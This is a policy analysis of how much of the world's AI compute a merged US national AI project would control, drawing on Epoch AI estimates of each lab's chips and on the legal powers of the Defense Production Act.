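# How much of the world's AI compute would one national AI project control?

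## What would be merged, and how is a share of world compute counted?

A national AI project is a programme in which a government brings its country's leading AI developers, and the computers they run on, under a single direction. People usually compare it with the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort that built the first atomic bombs. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) reduces the idea to three features: the US government starts the project, private AI resources go into it, and spending reaches about the same fraction of national output as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak. The second feature is the merger, which concentrates control of existing chips without adding to the world's supply.

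One argument for merging AI projects is that pooling the West's computing power would speed up its AI development and lengthen its lead over China, though China might speed up in response. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines this argument. The argument's strength depends on what share of the world's computing power the project would hold. Two people who agree on the facts about every chip can still give answers that differ by a factor of two or more, because they count differently.

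### Chips, operations and H100-equivalents

Training or running an AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, most of which can run in parallel. AI chips are processors built for this work. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own. AI compute means the processing power of chips suited to large AI models. Counts of it leave out ordinary processors because they are far less effective at this work.

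A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is the FLOP it can do each second. Nvidia's H100 has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for numbers stored in eight binary digits, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI chips. Real workloads run slower. Berg and Ho assume 40% of the rated speed, at which one H100 performs about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. They estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run of that size would occupy roughly 3,000 H100s for 100 days.

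Chips differ in speed, so a count of chips is a poor measure of compute. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100 as its reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The number of H100e is the number of chips times the ratio of their peak 8-bit speed to the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. One of Amazon's Trainium2 chips counts as about two-thirds of an H100e.

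*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a slightly different rule. It multiplies a chip's speed by the number of digits in each value and ignores any chip less than about a quarter as efficient as the H100. In most cases the two rules give similar results, because a chip that works with numbers half as long usually does about twice as many operations. Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025 was also close to Epoch AI's later estimate of about 20 million sold.

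The larger weakness is that both rules measure arithmetic speed, while generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory. Dean switches to memory speed when working out how many AI systems a company could run at once. Nvidia's B200 is worth 2.2 H100s by memory speed and 2.5 by arithmetic. The difference is larger for the specialised chip that Dean expects in 2027, which would be worth 200 H100s by memory speed and 100 by arithmetic.

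### Why compute stands for an AI project's strength

Training sets a model's internal numbers from data. Inference is running the trained model, for customers or for the developer's own staff. Developers also use a great deal of compute on experiments, which are smaller runs that test an idea before a big one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to serving users. In 2024, experiments took more of its research and training compute than final training runs did. A lab's total compute is therefore much larger than what it uses for any one model.

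More compute allows bigger training runs and more experiments. If AI systems come to do the research, compute also determines how many researchers a project has. Dean forecasts that at the end of 2027 the leading company will use 6% of its compute to run 600,000 copies of its AI researchers and another 35% to run their experiments.

Some people doubt that compute matters so much. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, John Villasenor argued in a piece for the Brookings Institution that scarcity drives innovation, and that US limits on chip exports were pushing Chinese firms towards more efficient methods. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, replies that algorithms and chips have both been getting more efficient for ten years, and that developers have responded by using more compute. This seems right, but it leaves open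 the harder question of how much better a lab becomes with twice the chips.

### Whose chips, and which ones?

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so it lists very little compute under the two labs. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. A companion database, described in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), counts the same chips under the labs that use them.

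Both counts are sound, but they shouldn't be combined, because adding OpenAI's compute to Microsoft's would count the chips that Microsoft rents to OpenAI twice. The difference between owning and renting chips would also matter to a government. If it took over only OpenAI, it would acquire staff, models and rental contracts, but hardly any hardware.

Some chips are hard to assign to a lab. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, and that hardware may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI leaves it out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI did not pay for it. It does count similar machines that run Anthropic's models in other companies' clouds, roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute, because Anthropic pays for those. For a merger, the better test would be whether the lab controls the chips and could switch them to research, but that is less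 clear than who pays for them.

The share also depends on whether the world total counts chips sold or chips in service. Makers book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, and installation takes weeks or months more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to come into service, and about 12 million if they take two. A project running 4 million H100e would hold 20%, 25% or 33% of the world total, depending on which of these three figures is used.

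Running chips are the fairer basis for a lab's share, because the best evidence on what labs use is the electrical capacity of working data centres. The one-quarter lag, and the 16 million it gives, are reasonable middle values. In May 2025 CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, reported about three months from delivery to paid use, and by the end of that year it reported only weeks. But Nvidia may book its revenue well before CoreWeave or similar companies receive the machines, so the full lag could be longer.

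The lab's figure and the world total should also be from the same date, because the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025. Dividing a lab's December figure by the previous June's world total would inflate its share by about 70%.

"American compute" can mean chips on American soil or chips that American companies own anywhere. The two counts differ because the big US cloud companies often build abroad. Epoch AI's total for China covers companies based in the People's Republic but not the Chinese state, and it leaves out smuggled chips. Chinese firms also use hardware in other countries. Dean estimates that China's four largest technology companies owned about 9% of world compute in late 2024, but that Chinese users had about 14%, including chips in places such as Malaysia and Singapore.

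Counting compute by location would probably best show what a government could physically seize, but nobody can yet do this well. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites, which hold only an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Most published national shares are therefore based at least partly on where the compute's owner has its headquarters.

Finally, a lab may be one division of a larger company, which makes its share of compute harder to estimate. Google owned around a quarter of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and about half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business. Its lab, Google DeepMind, shares the rest with search, advertising and other products, though some of the cloud half goes to customers using DeepMind's models. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind accounts for somewhat less than half of Google's total. Meta's frontier models likewise run on the same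 sort of chips as the systems that choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. The estimates for both labs are uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could plausibly be anything from 1 million to 2.5 million H100e.

### Three sizes of merger, and the gain from merging

These choices leave three different things that a merged project might be.

| Size of merger | What goes into the project | How to count it |
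|---|---|---|
| Labs only | The compute that the country's frontier labs use, whether they own it or rent it | By use, chips running |
| All companies | Every AI chip that the country's companies own, whoever rents it | By ownership and headquarters |
| Reachable compute | The part of the all-company total that a government could bring together | By ownership, minus chips too scattered, too badly needed elsewhere or too hard to secure |

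*AI 2027* is the best-known example of the reachable kind. In one of its endings, the leading company's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%, although the United States as a whole has 70%. The scenario excludes the remaining 20% of the world's compute because it is in small clusters, serves critical purposes or would be too hard to gather and protect.

A share of world compute says how big the project is compared with everyone on Earth. It does not say how much the merger changed, and for that the useful number is the gain from merging:

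gain from merging = compute of the merged project ÷ compute of its largest member before the merger

Suppose a country has three labs that use 10, 8 and 6 units of compute, in a world with 60. Merged, they have 24 units, which is a 40% share and a gain of 2.4 (24 divided by the largest lab's 10). If the country's companies own 42 units in all, including the 24 that the labs use, pooling everything would give a 70% share and a gain of 4.2. If the government can reach only 30 of the 42, the share is 50% and the gain is 3.

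The formula for the gain doesn't include the world total, so in a labs-only merger, uncertainty about how many chips are running worldwide affects the share but not the gain. The two numbers can also move in opposite directions. If the largest lab grows from 10 units to 20 while everyone else stays the same size, the world total rises to 70 units and the merged labs would hold 34 of them, which raises their share from 40% to 49%. The gain falls from 2.4 to 1.7, because the largest lab already has most of the compute that the merger would combine.

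"Largest member" here means the lab that uses the most compute, not the company that owns the most. Compared with all of Google, which has a quarter of the world's compute, even a project holding 70% would show a gain of only 2.8. *AI 2027* implies a gain of 2.5, while Berg and Ho estimate 4 to 5 for the United States, probably partly because they assume that the merger includes most of the country's compute.

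### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other respects, big enough to let an actor dominate the world completely, whether or not it does so.

Military superiority is the obvious way to get there. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers another way, in which the country that leads in AI out-produces everyone else without attacking anyone.

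Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter, notes that the gap in capability between the leader and its rivals is what matters on either route. Nobody can measure that gap in advance, but compute can be estimated, and there is some reason to think the two are correlated. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* treats a country's compute as increasingly decisive for whether it can build advanced AI, profit from it and resist pressure from abroad. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work. In the long run, output in the model grows in proportion to compute and labour, and the growth comes from adding compute.

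Grace also points out that very capable AI gives nobody such an advantage while many different owners control its copies. A merger could therefore matter even though it adds no chips, because it turns several owners into one. The size of that owner is also important, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano explains in a guest section of the same post. Small groups normally lose a technical lead because the rest of the world does more research than they can. Christiano reckons that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else.

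If output rises in proportion to compute, a project with 1% of the world's chips must get 99 times as much out of each chip as everyone else does to match their combined output. A project with 40% needs only 1.5 times as much. This calculation overstates the strength of the rest of the world by treating it as a single rival that pools its efforts, and it leaves out armies, energy supplies and factories.

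## Which American proposals would pool the labs' compute, and could the government do it?

Most of the well-known American proposals for a national AI project would not pool the labs' compute. Instead, the government would buy from the companies, supervise them or build a secure site of its own. The idea of merging the labs appears mainly in the writing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. No government had carried out such a merger by early December 2026. People usually cite the Defense Production Act (DPA) as the law that would allow it. The DPA can give the president priority in buying chips, but it gives no clear power to take over the companies that own them.

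### What each proposal would pool

The most official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the commission's top recommendation in November 2024 was for Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. Leading AI companies would get long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI products its highest priority rating, so that suppliers would fill the programme's orders first.

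The recommendation is a plan for buying things, despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The companies would stay separate and keep their own chips, so the recommendation as written would not create a merged project whose share of the world's compute could be calculated.

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that the leading labs will merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). He imagines an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud companies and the government, rather than the military employing the researchers directly. In his scenario, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, Congress would put trillions of dollars into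 chips and power, and the project would use every GPU it could find.

Including the cloud companies in the venture makes a large difference because OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips. With the chips' owners included, the venture could draw on most of American companies' compute. Aschenbrenner gives no figure for the project's share. His description makes the share hard to estimate, because he wants Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies to take part and much of the compute would be new.

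He mainly claims that the project will happen, whether or not it is a good idea. He points to March 2020, when Congress went from ignoring the coronavirus to spending more than 10% of national output within weeks, and to the Manhattan Project, which officials neglected for two years before taking it seriously. These examples are good evidence that a frightened government can suddenly spend a great deal, but weaker evidence for a merger, because Congress did not respond to the pandemic by combining competing companies.

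The most detailed plan comes from Gladstone AI, a consultancy that spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, data centre builders and former special forces operators. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) propose a partnership between the government and the labs to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all tasks. They think the Department of Energy would probably have to own the project. But most of the specialists they asked, including government officials, thought the government would be bad at running it day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the government's role to high-level supervision and to monitoring security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command.

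A merger between labs comes up only in a footnote, as an example of how to pay investors. Each lab's backers might receive a share of the revenue based on the lab's market value when it merged. Investors would stay involved because of the project's cost. Harris and Harris expected the big cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget, and they think a secure national project would cost significantly more than that each year.

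Harris and Harris also doubt that the existing data centres are secure enough. After a team of former special forces operators toured one, the pair concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months. They propose cheap fixes for some of these weaknesses, but they want the project itself to have a new data centre, far from cities, with security designed in from the beginning.

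This would greatly reduce the compute that a merger could use for its most sensitive work. Harris and Harris suggest a site that draws about a gigawatt. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, a gigawatt runs about 700,000 H100s, or 3.5% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. Even so, a project confined to one such site would probably have had less compute than Google DeepMind alone at that date.

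The debate has since moved towards public ownership. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), the journalist Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer had already argued the other side in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that every big change in communications technology has led to calls for political control. How much compute a government would gain depends on which companies it nationalised. Taking only the labs that rent their chips would add little, while taking Microsoft, Amazon and Google would give it a large part of the world's stock, along with a great deal of business unrelated to frontier AI.

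### The government's own machines

The government already has a smaller programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform for research. Private companies take part as partners and suppliers, so the mission coordinates the government's own compute and adds to it, but doesn't pool the private AI labs' compute.

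The laboratories' machines are small by the standards of the AI industry:

| Machine | AI chips | Approximate H100e | Compared with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado, Los Alamos | 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper | 2,600 | 0.01% |
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | 44,500 AMD MI300A | 44,000 | 0.2% |
| Solstice, Argonne (planned) | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 250,000 | 1.3% |

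The figure for Solstice assumes that each chip is worth 2.5 H100s, and it overstates Solstice's share of the world's compute because it uses an old world total. If the world's stock tripled in 2026, as it roughly did in 2025, Solstice would be about 0.4% of it. Google DeepMind probably had four to ten times as much compute at the end of 2025 as Solstice will have.

Federal agencies also rent computing from cloud companies, but those chips are already part of the private stock.

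OpenAI has urged Congress to buy more compute for the government. Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, wrote to the four leaders of Congress in May to ask for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and operators under government control. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the emergency oil stock. His best example was the Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos was able to run OpenAI's o3 model on it for national security research because the machine was already there. He called this an exception and said the government had underinvested in such capacity.

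OpenAI stands to gain, since agencies with more chips could run more of its models, but the table suggests that Lehane is right about the shortage. His proposal is also quite different from a merger, because the government would mainly use the machines to run finished models securely, while OpenAI would keep its own compute and go on training new ones.

Lehane's letter also cites a newspaper report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help the spy agencies catch up on AI. That is only 3% of what Harris and Harris expected the cloud companies to spend on infrastructure in 2025. To control a large share of the world's compute, a national project would have to get nearly all of it from private companies, at least at first.

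### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Three parts of it remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026): Title I on orders and allocation, Title III on financial help for industry, and Title VII on definitions and various other powers.

The simplest of these powers is issuing priority orders. Under Title I, the president can require a company to accept a contract needed for national defence and to fill it ahead of other work. Officials give the order a priority rating and can specify a delivery date, according to a shorter Congressional Research Service note (2026).

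If the Department of Energy wanted 500,000 GPUs for a national project, it could place a rated order with Nvidia, which would have to supply the department before Microsoft or Meta. Title I also covers services, so the department might instead place a rated order for computing time with a cloud company, which would have to make room by delaying other customers. The cloud company would keep its chips, but a count of compute by user would attribute them to the project. This is probably the easiest way for a government to assemble a large amount of compute quickly. The government would still have to pay for all of it, so the project's size would depend on how much Congress was willing to spend.

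Allocation is a stronger power that lets the president decide how to divide a scarce supply. The president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. A very large AI project might pass this test more easily than a small one, because buying a large part of the world's chips on the open market would cause such disruption.

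Title I is better suited to directing new chips than chips a company has already installed. But if the world's stock triples in a year, two-thirds of the chips at the end of that year are new, so a government that directed only new deliveries could still change who held most of the compute within about a year. The government would need to pay for the chips and find somewhere to run them, and it could bind American sellers more easily than foreign ones.

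Title III lets the president use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to increase the supply of things that national defence needs. The sums are small beside the AI industry's spending. In October 2026, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for US oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for all DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027, but $18.8 billion of that was for chemicals, strategic materials, missiles and munitions.

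The voluntary agreements in Title VII are the part of the act that comes closest to a merger. According to The Conference Board, a business research group, they let companies coordinate in ways that might otherwise break antitrust and contract law. Because the labs are competitors, antitrust authorities could normally challenge a merger between them, or investigate an agreement to divide up research or limit what each lab sells. Under a voluntary agreement, the labs might be able to share data centres or train one model together with less legal risk.

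But the agreements are voluntary, and a lab that expected to win on its own would have good reason to refuse. Title VII also lets the government keep a pool of industry executives who volunteer for public service in an emergency. The pool would help a national project find managers, but it wouldn't entitle the project to anyone's research staff.

How much of this applies to frontier AI is uncertain. President Trump said in September 2026 that existing laws, including the DPA, already let the government rein in AI threats (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Experts warned in the same article that nobody had tested these laws on frontier models. The DPA's drafters had factories and raw materials in mind. A court would probably accept an order for GPUs, since it looks much like an order for steel, but an order to stop one training run and start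 another would be much harder to defend.

The act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but most of its powers will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews them. Congress has renewed them at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and after their revival they were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, extended them to the current date. The bill became law at the beginning of September, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported.

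In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the act to September 2031 but let the president use the priority power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could restrict how presidents use Title I. The restriction would probably not matter much for an AI project, because the president declares national emergencies, and anyone attempting a merger on this scale would surely describe the situation as one.

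### Could the government take over a company?

Title II of the original DPA allowed the president to requisition private property when national defence needed it, according to Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. Congress let that power lapse on 30 June 1953, according to Nicastro (2024) of the Congressional Research Service in testimony to a House committee. The remaining parts of the act let the government buy from a company, rank its orders and help it expand, but contain no comparable power to seize its data centres or order its owners to merge with a rival.

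A president might try anyway, but the best-known precedent is against it. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. Title II was still in force then, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using it. Title II is no longer in force, so a president who seized data centres today could not rely on it.

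Compensation would be another obstacle. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes, and courts usually base this on market value. The largest cloud companies are each worth trillions of dollars. Taking only their AI data centres, or only the use of them for a few years, would cost much less, but the government would have to separate those sites from the rest of each company's business and keep the original staff running them.

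The closest test so far came in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic in a dispute over how the military could use its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*). The threat shows that officials are willing to consider using the act against a frontier lab. It is weaker evidence about a merger, because a Pentagon victory would have given the military more freedom to use Anthropic's models but left Anthropic a separate company with its own compute.

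Buying shares would be a gentler approach. News reports in 2026 described talks about government stakes in AI labs, and the Pentagon already invests directly in some private companies. But in June a Senate defence panel proposed an oversight board, regular briefings and limits on the Pentagon's investments, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026). Small stakes in several labs would give the government some influence over each, but the labs could keep competing and wouldn't have to share their chips. To pool the chips, the government would need controlling stakes or the agreement of the other shareholders.

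Under current law, the most plausible American project would be one in which the labs join a voluntary agreement, the government uses priority orders to reserve computing time in the cloud companies' data centres, and Congress pays for it. In *AI 2027*, a fictional president uses the DPA to move rival companies' compute to the leading lab, which relies on a much bolder reading of the act.

These limits apply to a president acting without new legislation. Congress could restore a requisition power like the old Title II or pass a law written for AI companies, and it might do so within weeks in the kind of crisis Aschenbrenner expects. The companies could still sue over compensation, but they would have a much weaker case against the takeover itself.

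## How much would the leading American labs hold if they were merged as they stand?

If the five American labs with the most compute had merged at the end of 2025, they would have held a little over a third of the AI compute running in the world. That is about three and a half times what OpenAI, the largest of them, used. By the end of 2026 their combined share will probably be between 44% and 50%, but their total will still be about three and a half times the largest lab's.

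The five labs are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI, which became SpaceXAI after SpaceX bought it. None of them publishes a full account of its chips. The best estimates come from a study Epoch AI published in May 2026 and a fuller set of models it released in September. Microsoft and Amazon also train large AI models, but Epoch AI leaves them out because it does not know how much compute they use for this. A merger of every serious American developer would therefore hold somewhat more compute.

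### How Epoch AI estimated each lab's compute

OpenAI is the easiest to estimate of the labs that rent, because it has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into compute, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips each year as Nvidia was selling. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s equals about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI had both kinds, averaging roughly 900 H100e per megawatt, so its 1.9 gigawatts equals about 1.7 million H100e.

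The main doubt is what OpenAI meant by 1.9 gigawatts. If the figure included cooling and other building overheads, the compute could be up to 30% lower. Epoch AI gives this reading a one-in-ten chance. It also estimated the compute separately by dividing OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices, and got 1.64 million H100e. The two results are close, so the estimate for OpenAI is probably about right.

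The evidence on Anthropic is second-hand. OpenAI estimated in a memo to its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but OpenAI had a reason to understate a rival's capacity. In May, Epoch AI said only that Anthropic probably had at least 1 million H100e. The September model assumes that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the rest ran Nvidia and Google chips, at 977, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

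Anthropic's spending is harder to explain. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, although it supposedly had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Its chips may have been cheaper, or much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year. The physical evidence supports the higher estimate, based on power. Amazon's Indiana campus was running about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 for Anthropic by the end of 2025, and an Amazon site in Mississippi probably provided up to 200,000 more. Anthropic also rented Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere.

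The xAI figure is the most reliable, because the company has described its two big sites near Memphis in some detail. Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100-generation chips and 30,000 Blackwells, together equal to 276,000 H100e. The first part of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, equal to another 278,000 H100e. Smaller sites and rented chips bring the total to between 600,000 and 700,000 H100e.

Epoch AI has to guess how much compute Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use. In May it reasoned that Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's compute and that each lab might use roughly half of its parent's chips, which would give the two labs a combined share of about 15% of the world total.

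The September model for DeepMind breaks the guess into parts:

1. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which about 69%, or 3.4 million, were running.
2. Half of those served Google's cloud business, according to Google's finance chief, and DeepMind's models took perhaps 35% of that half.
3. DeepMind's research and its consumer products took perhaps 57% of the other half.
4. Together these come to 46% of the running chips, or about 1.6 million H100e.

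The 35% and the 57% are the guesses. For the first, Epoch AI reasons that business customers of Gemini, DeepMind's main model, probably used less than 1 million H100e, since Anthropic and OpenAI both appeared to sell more to businesses than Google did. For the second, it uses a line in the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that is mostly AI research. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on it in 2025, nearly 90% of OpenAI's research and development budget, and Google pays less for its compute because it designs its own chips. But Google's other products also need those chips, so DeepMind's share of Google's compute could be from a third to two-thirds.

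The estimate for Meta's lab is even less certain, and Epoch AI itself calls it "vibe-sy". Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e and was running about three-quarters of them. Epoch AI gives the lab half of those running and adds about 90,000 rented H100e, for a total of about 1 million. One source for the half is two offhand remarks on a podcast that 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs went to recommending posts and advertisements. Another is a model by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, which assigns the lab about half of the compute Meta added in 2025.

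### The merged share at the end of 2025

The table uses the May figures, with Anthropic at 1 million H100e, xAI at 650,000 and the labs inside Google and Meta at 15% of the world total.

| World compute running (H100e) | OpenAI's share | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | All five labs | Gain from merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 14% | 28% | 43% | 3.0 |
| 16 million | 11% | 21% | 36% | 3.4 |
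| 20 million | 9% | 17% | 32% | 3.7 |

The last row counts every chip sold by the end of 2025, installed or not. Epoch AI puts the first three labs together at 20% to 30% and all five at less than half, which fits the first two rows. The gain varies in this table only because the May study gives the compute of DeepMind and Meta's lab as a percentage of the world total, so their compute rises with that total.

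In September, Epoch AI published median estimates of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's lab and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. These add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of a world total of 16 million and 3.5 times OpenAI's amount.

The same sum is 51% of 12 million, but the two-quarter delay behind the 12 million would also have left more of Google's and Meta's own chips uninstalled. Reducing both companies' running fleets to match lowers the five labs' total to about 5.6 million H100e, or 47%, which is consistent with the May finding that they had less than half. So most of the world's AI compute was still likely outside the five labs at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, to companies running freely available models and to AI for recommendations, images, video and biology.

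If the errors in the five estimates were independent, the total would probably lie between about 5 million and 7.5 million H100e, or 32% to 47% of 16 million. But the installation delay affects the estimates for both Google and Meta, so the errors aren't fully independent and the real range is a little wider.

The gain is also uncertain, mainly because DeepMind's compute is uncertain. If DeepMind had 2.5 million H100e, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would have been the largest lab, the five labs would have had 7.1 million in total, and the gain would have been 2.8. The largest possible gain from merging five labs is 5, which would require them all to be the same size.

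These results are well below what most people probably imagine when they hear of a Manhattan Project for AI. OpenAI's 11% is about half the share that *AI 2027* gives its leading company before the merger.

### Chips that could count twice

The main risk in adding up the labs' compute is counting rented chips twice, and it has grown since 2025 because the labs have begun renting from one another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at the two sites in mid-2026. Adding that figure to Anthropic's capacity counts the roughly 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1 twice.

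Epoch AI's table of record-setting data centres lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, even beside dates in 2024 and early 2025, when xAI was using the site itself. These labels describe the present arrangement, so a reader who took them as history would credit Anthropic with a large site that it did not have at the end of 2025.

Google both rents out chips and rents them from others. Adding all of its running chips to those of the other four labs would give about 8 million H100e, half of the world's compute. That total would count some of Anthropic's chips twice, because Anthropic rents them from Google, and would include chips that Google rents to unrelated customers. Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026, at $920 million a month. If Google's cloud business rents any of these to Anthropic, the same chips could be counted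 under three companies.

The merged total is the same whichever of the five labs is credited with Colossus 1, as long as only one is. But moving 280,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, one of the two biggest labs, reduces the gain from merging if Anthropic is the largest member.

The result also depends on whether we count the machines that cloud companies use to run the labs' models for their own customers. In May, Epoch AI thought counting them might add as much as 5% of world compute to the labs' share. Its September figures leave out the machines Microsoft uses for OpenAI's models. If those had a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet, including them would raise the merged share from 38% to 41%. It would also lower the gain to 3.0, because OpenAI would have been larger before the merger.

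Leaving out Microsoft's machines seems right because OpenAI doesn't control them and, after a renegotiation in April 2026, no longer receives a share of the revenue from them. If control is the test, some of Anthropic's cloud-run machines should be left out too, but that would change the merged share by less than one percentage point.

### Where the labs stand in late 2026

All of these figures are now a year old, and both the labs and the world total have grown a great deal since.

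Two estimates put the world total at about 42 million H100e at the end of September 2026. For the first, makers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, based on the sales figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*, and the compute they add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If it kept growing at that rate in 2026, total sales since the start of the boom reached about 42 million by the end of September and will reach about 53 million by the end of December. The second estimate starts from the roughly 16 million H100e sold by the end of September 2025. According to a November finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which also gives about 42 million if the finding refers to the whole stock and its year ended in September.

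If chips still take a quarter to come into service, about 42 million H100e will be running at the end of 2026. If they take two quarters, the figure would be 33 million.

This is somewhat slower than the tripling of 2025. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and it may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. There was no such pause for Google's chips, since Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

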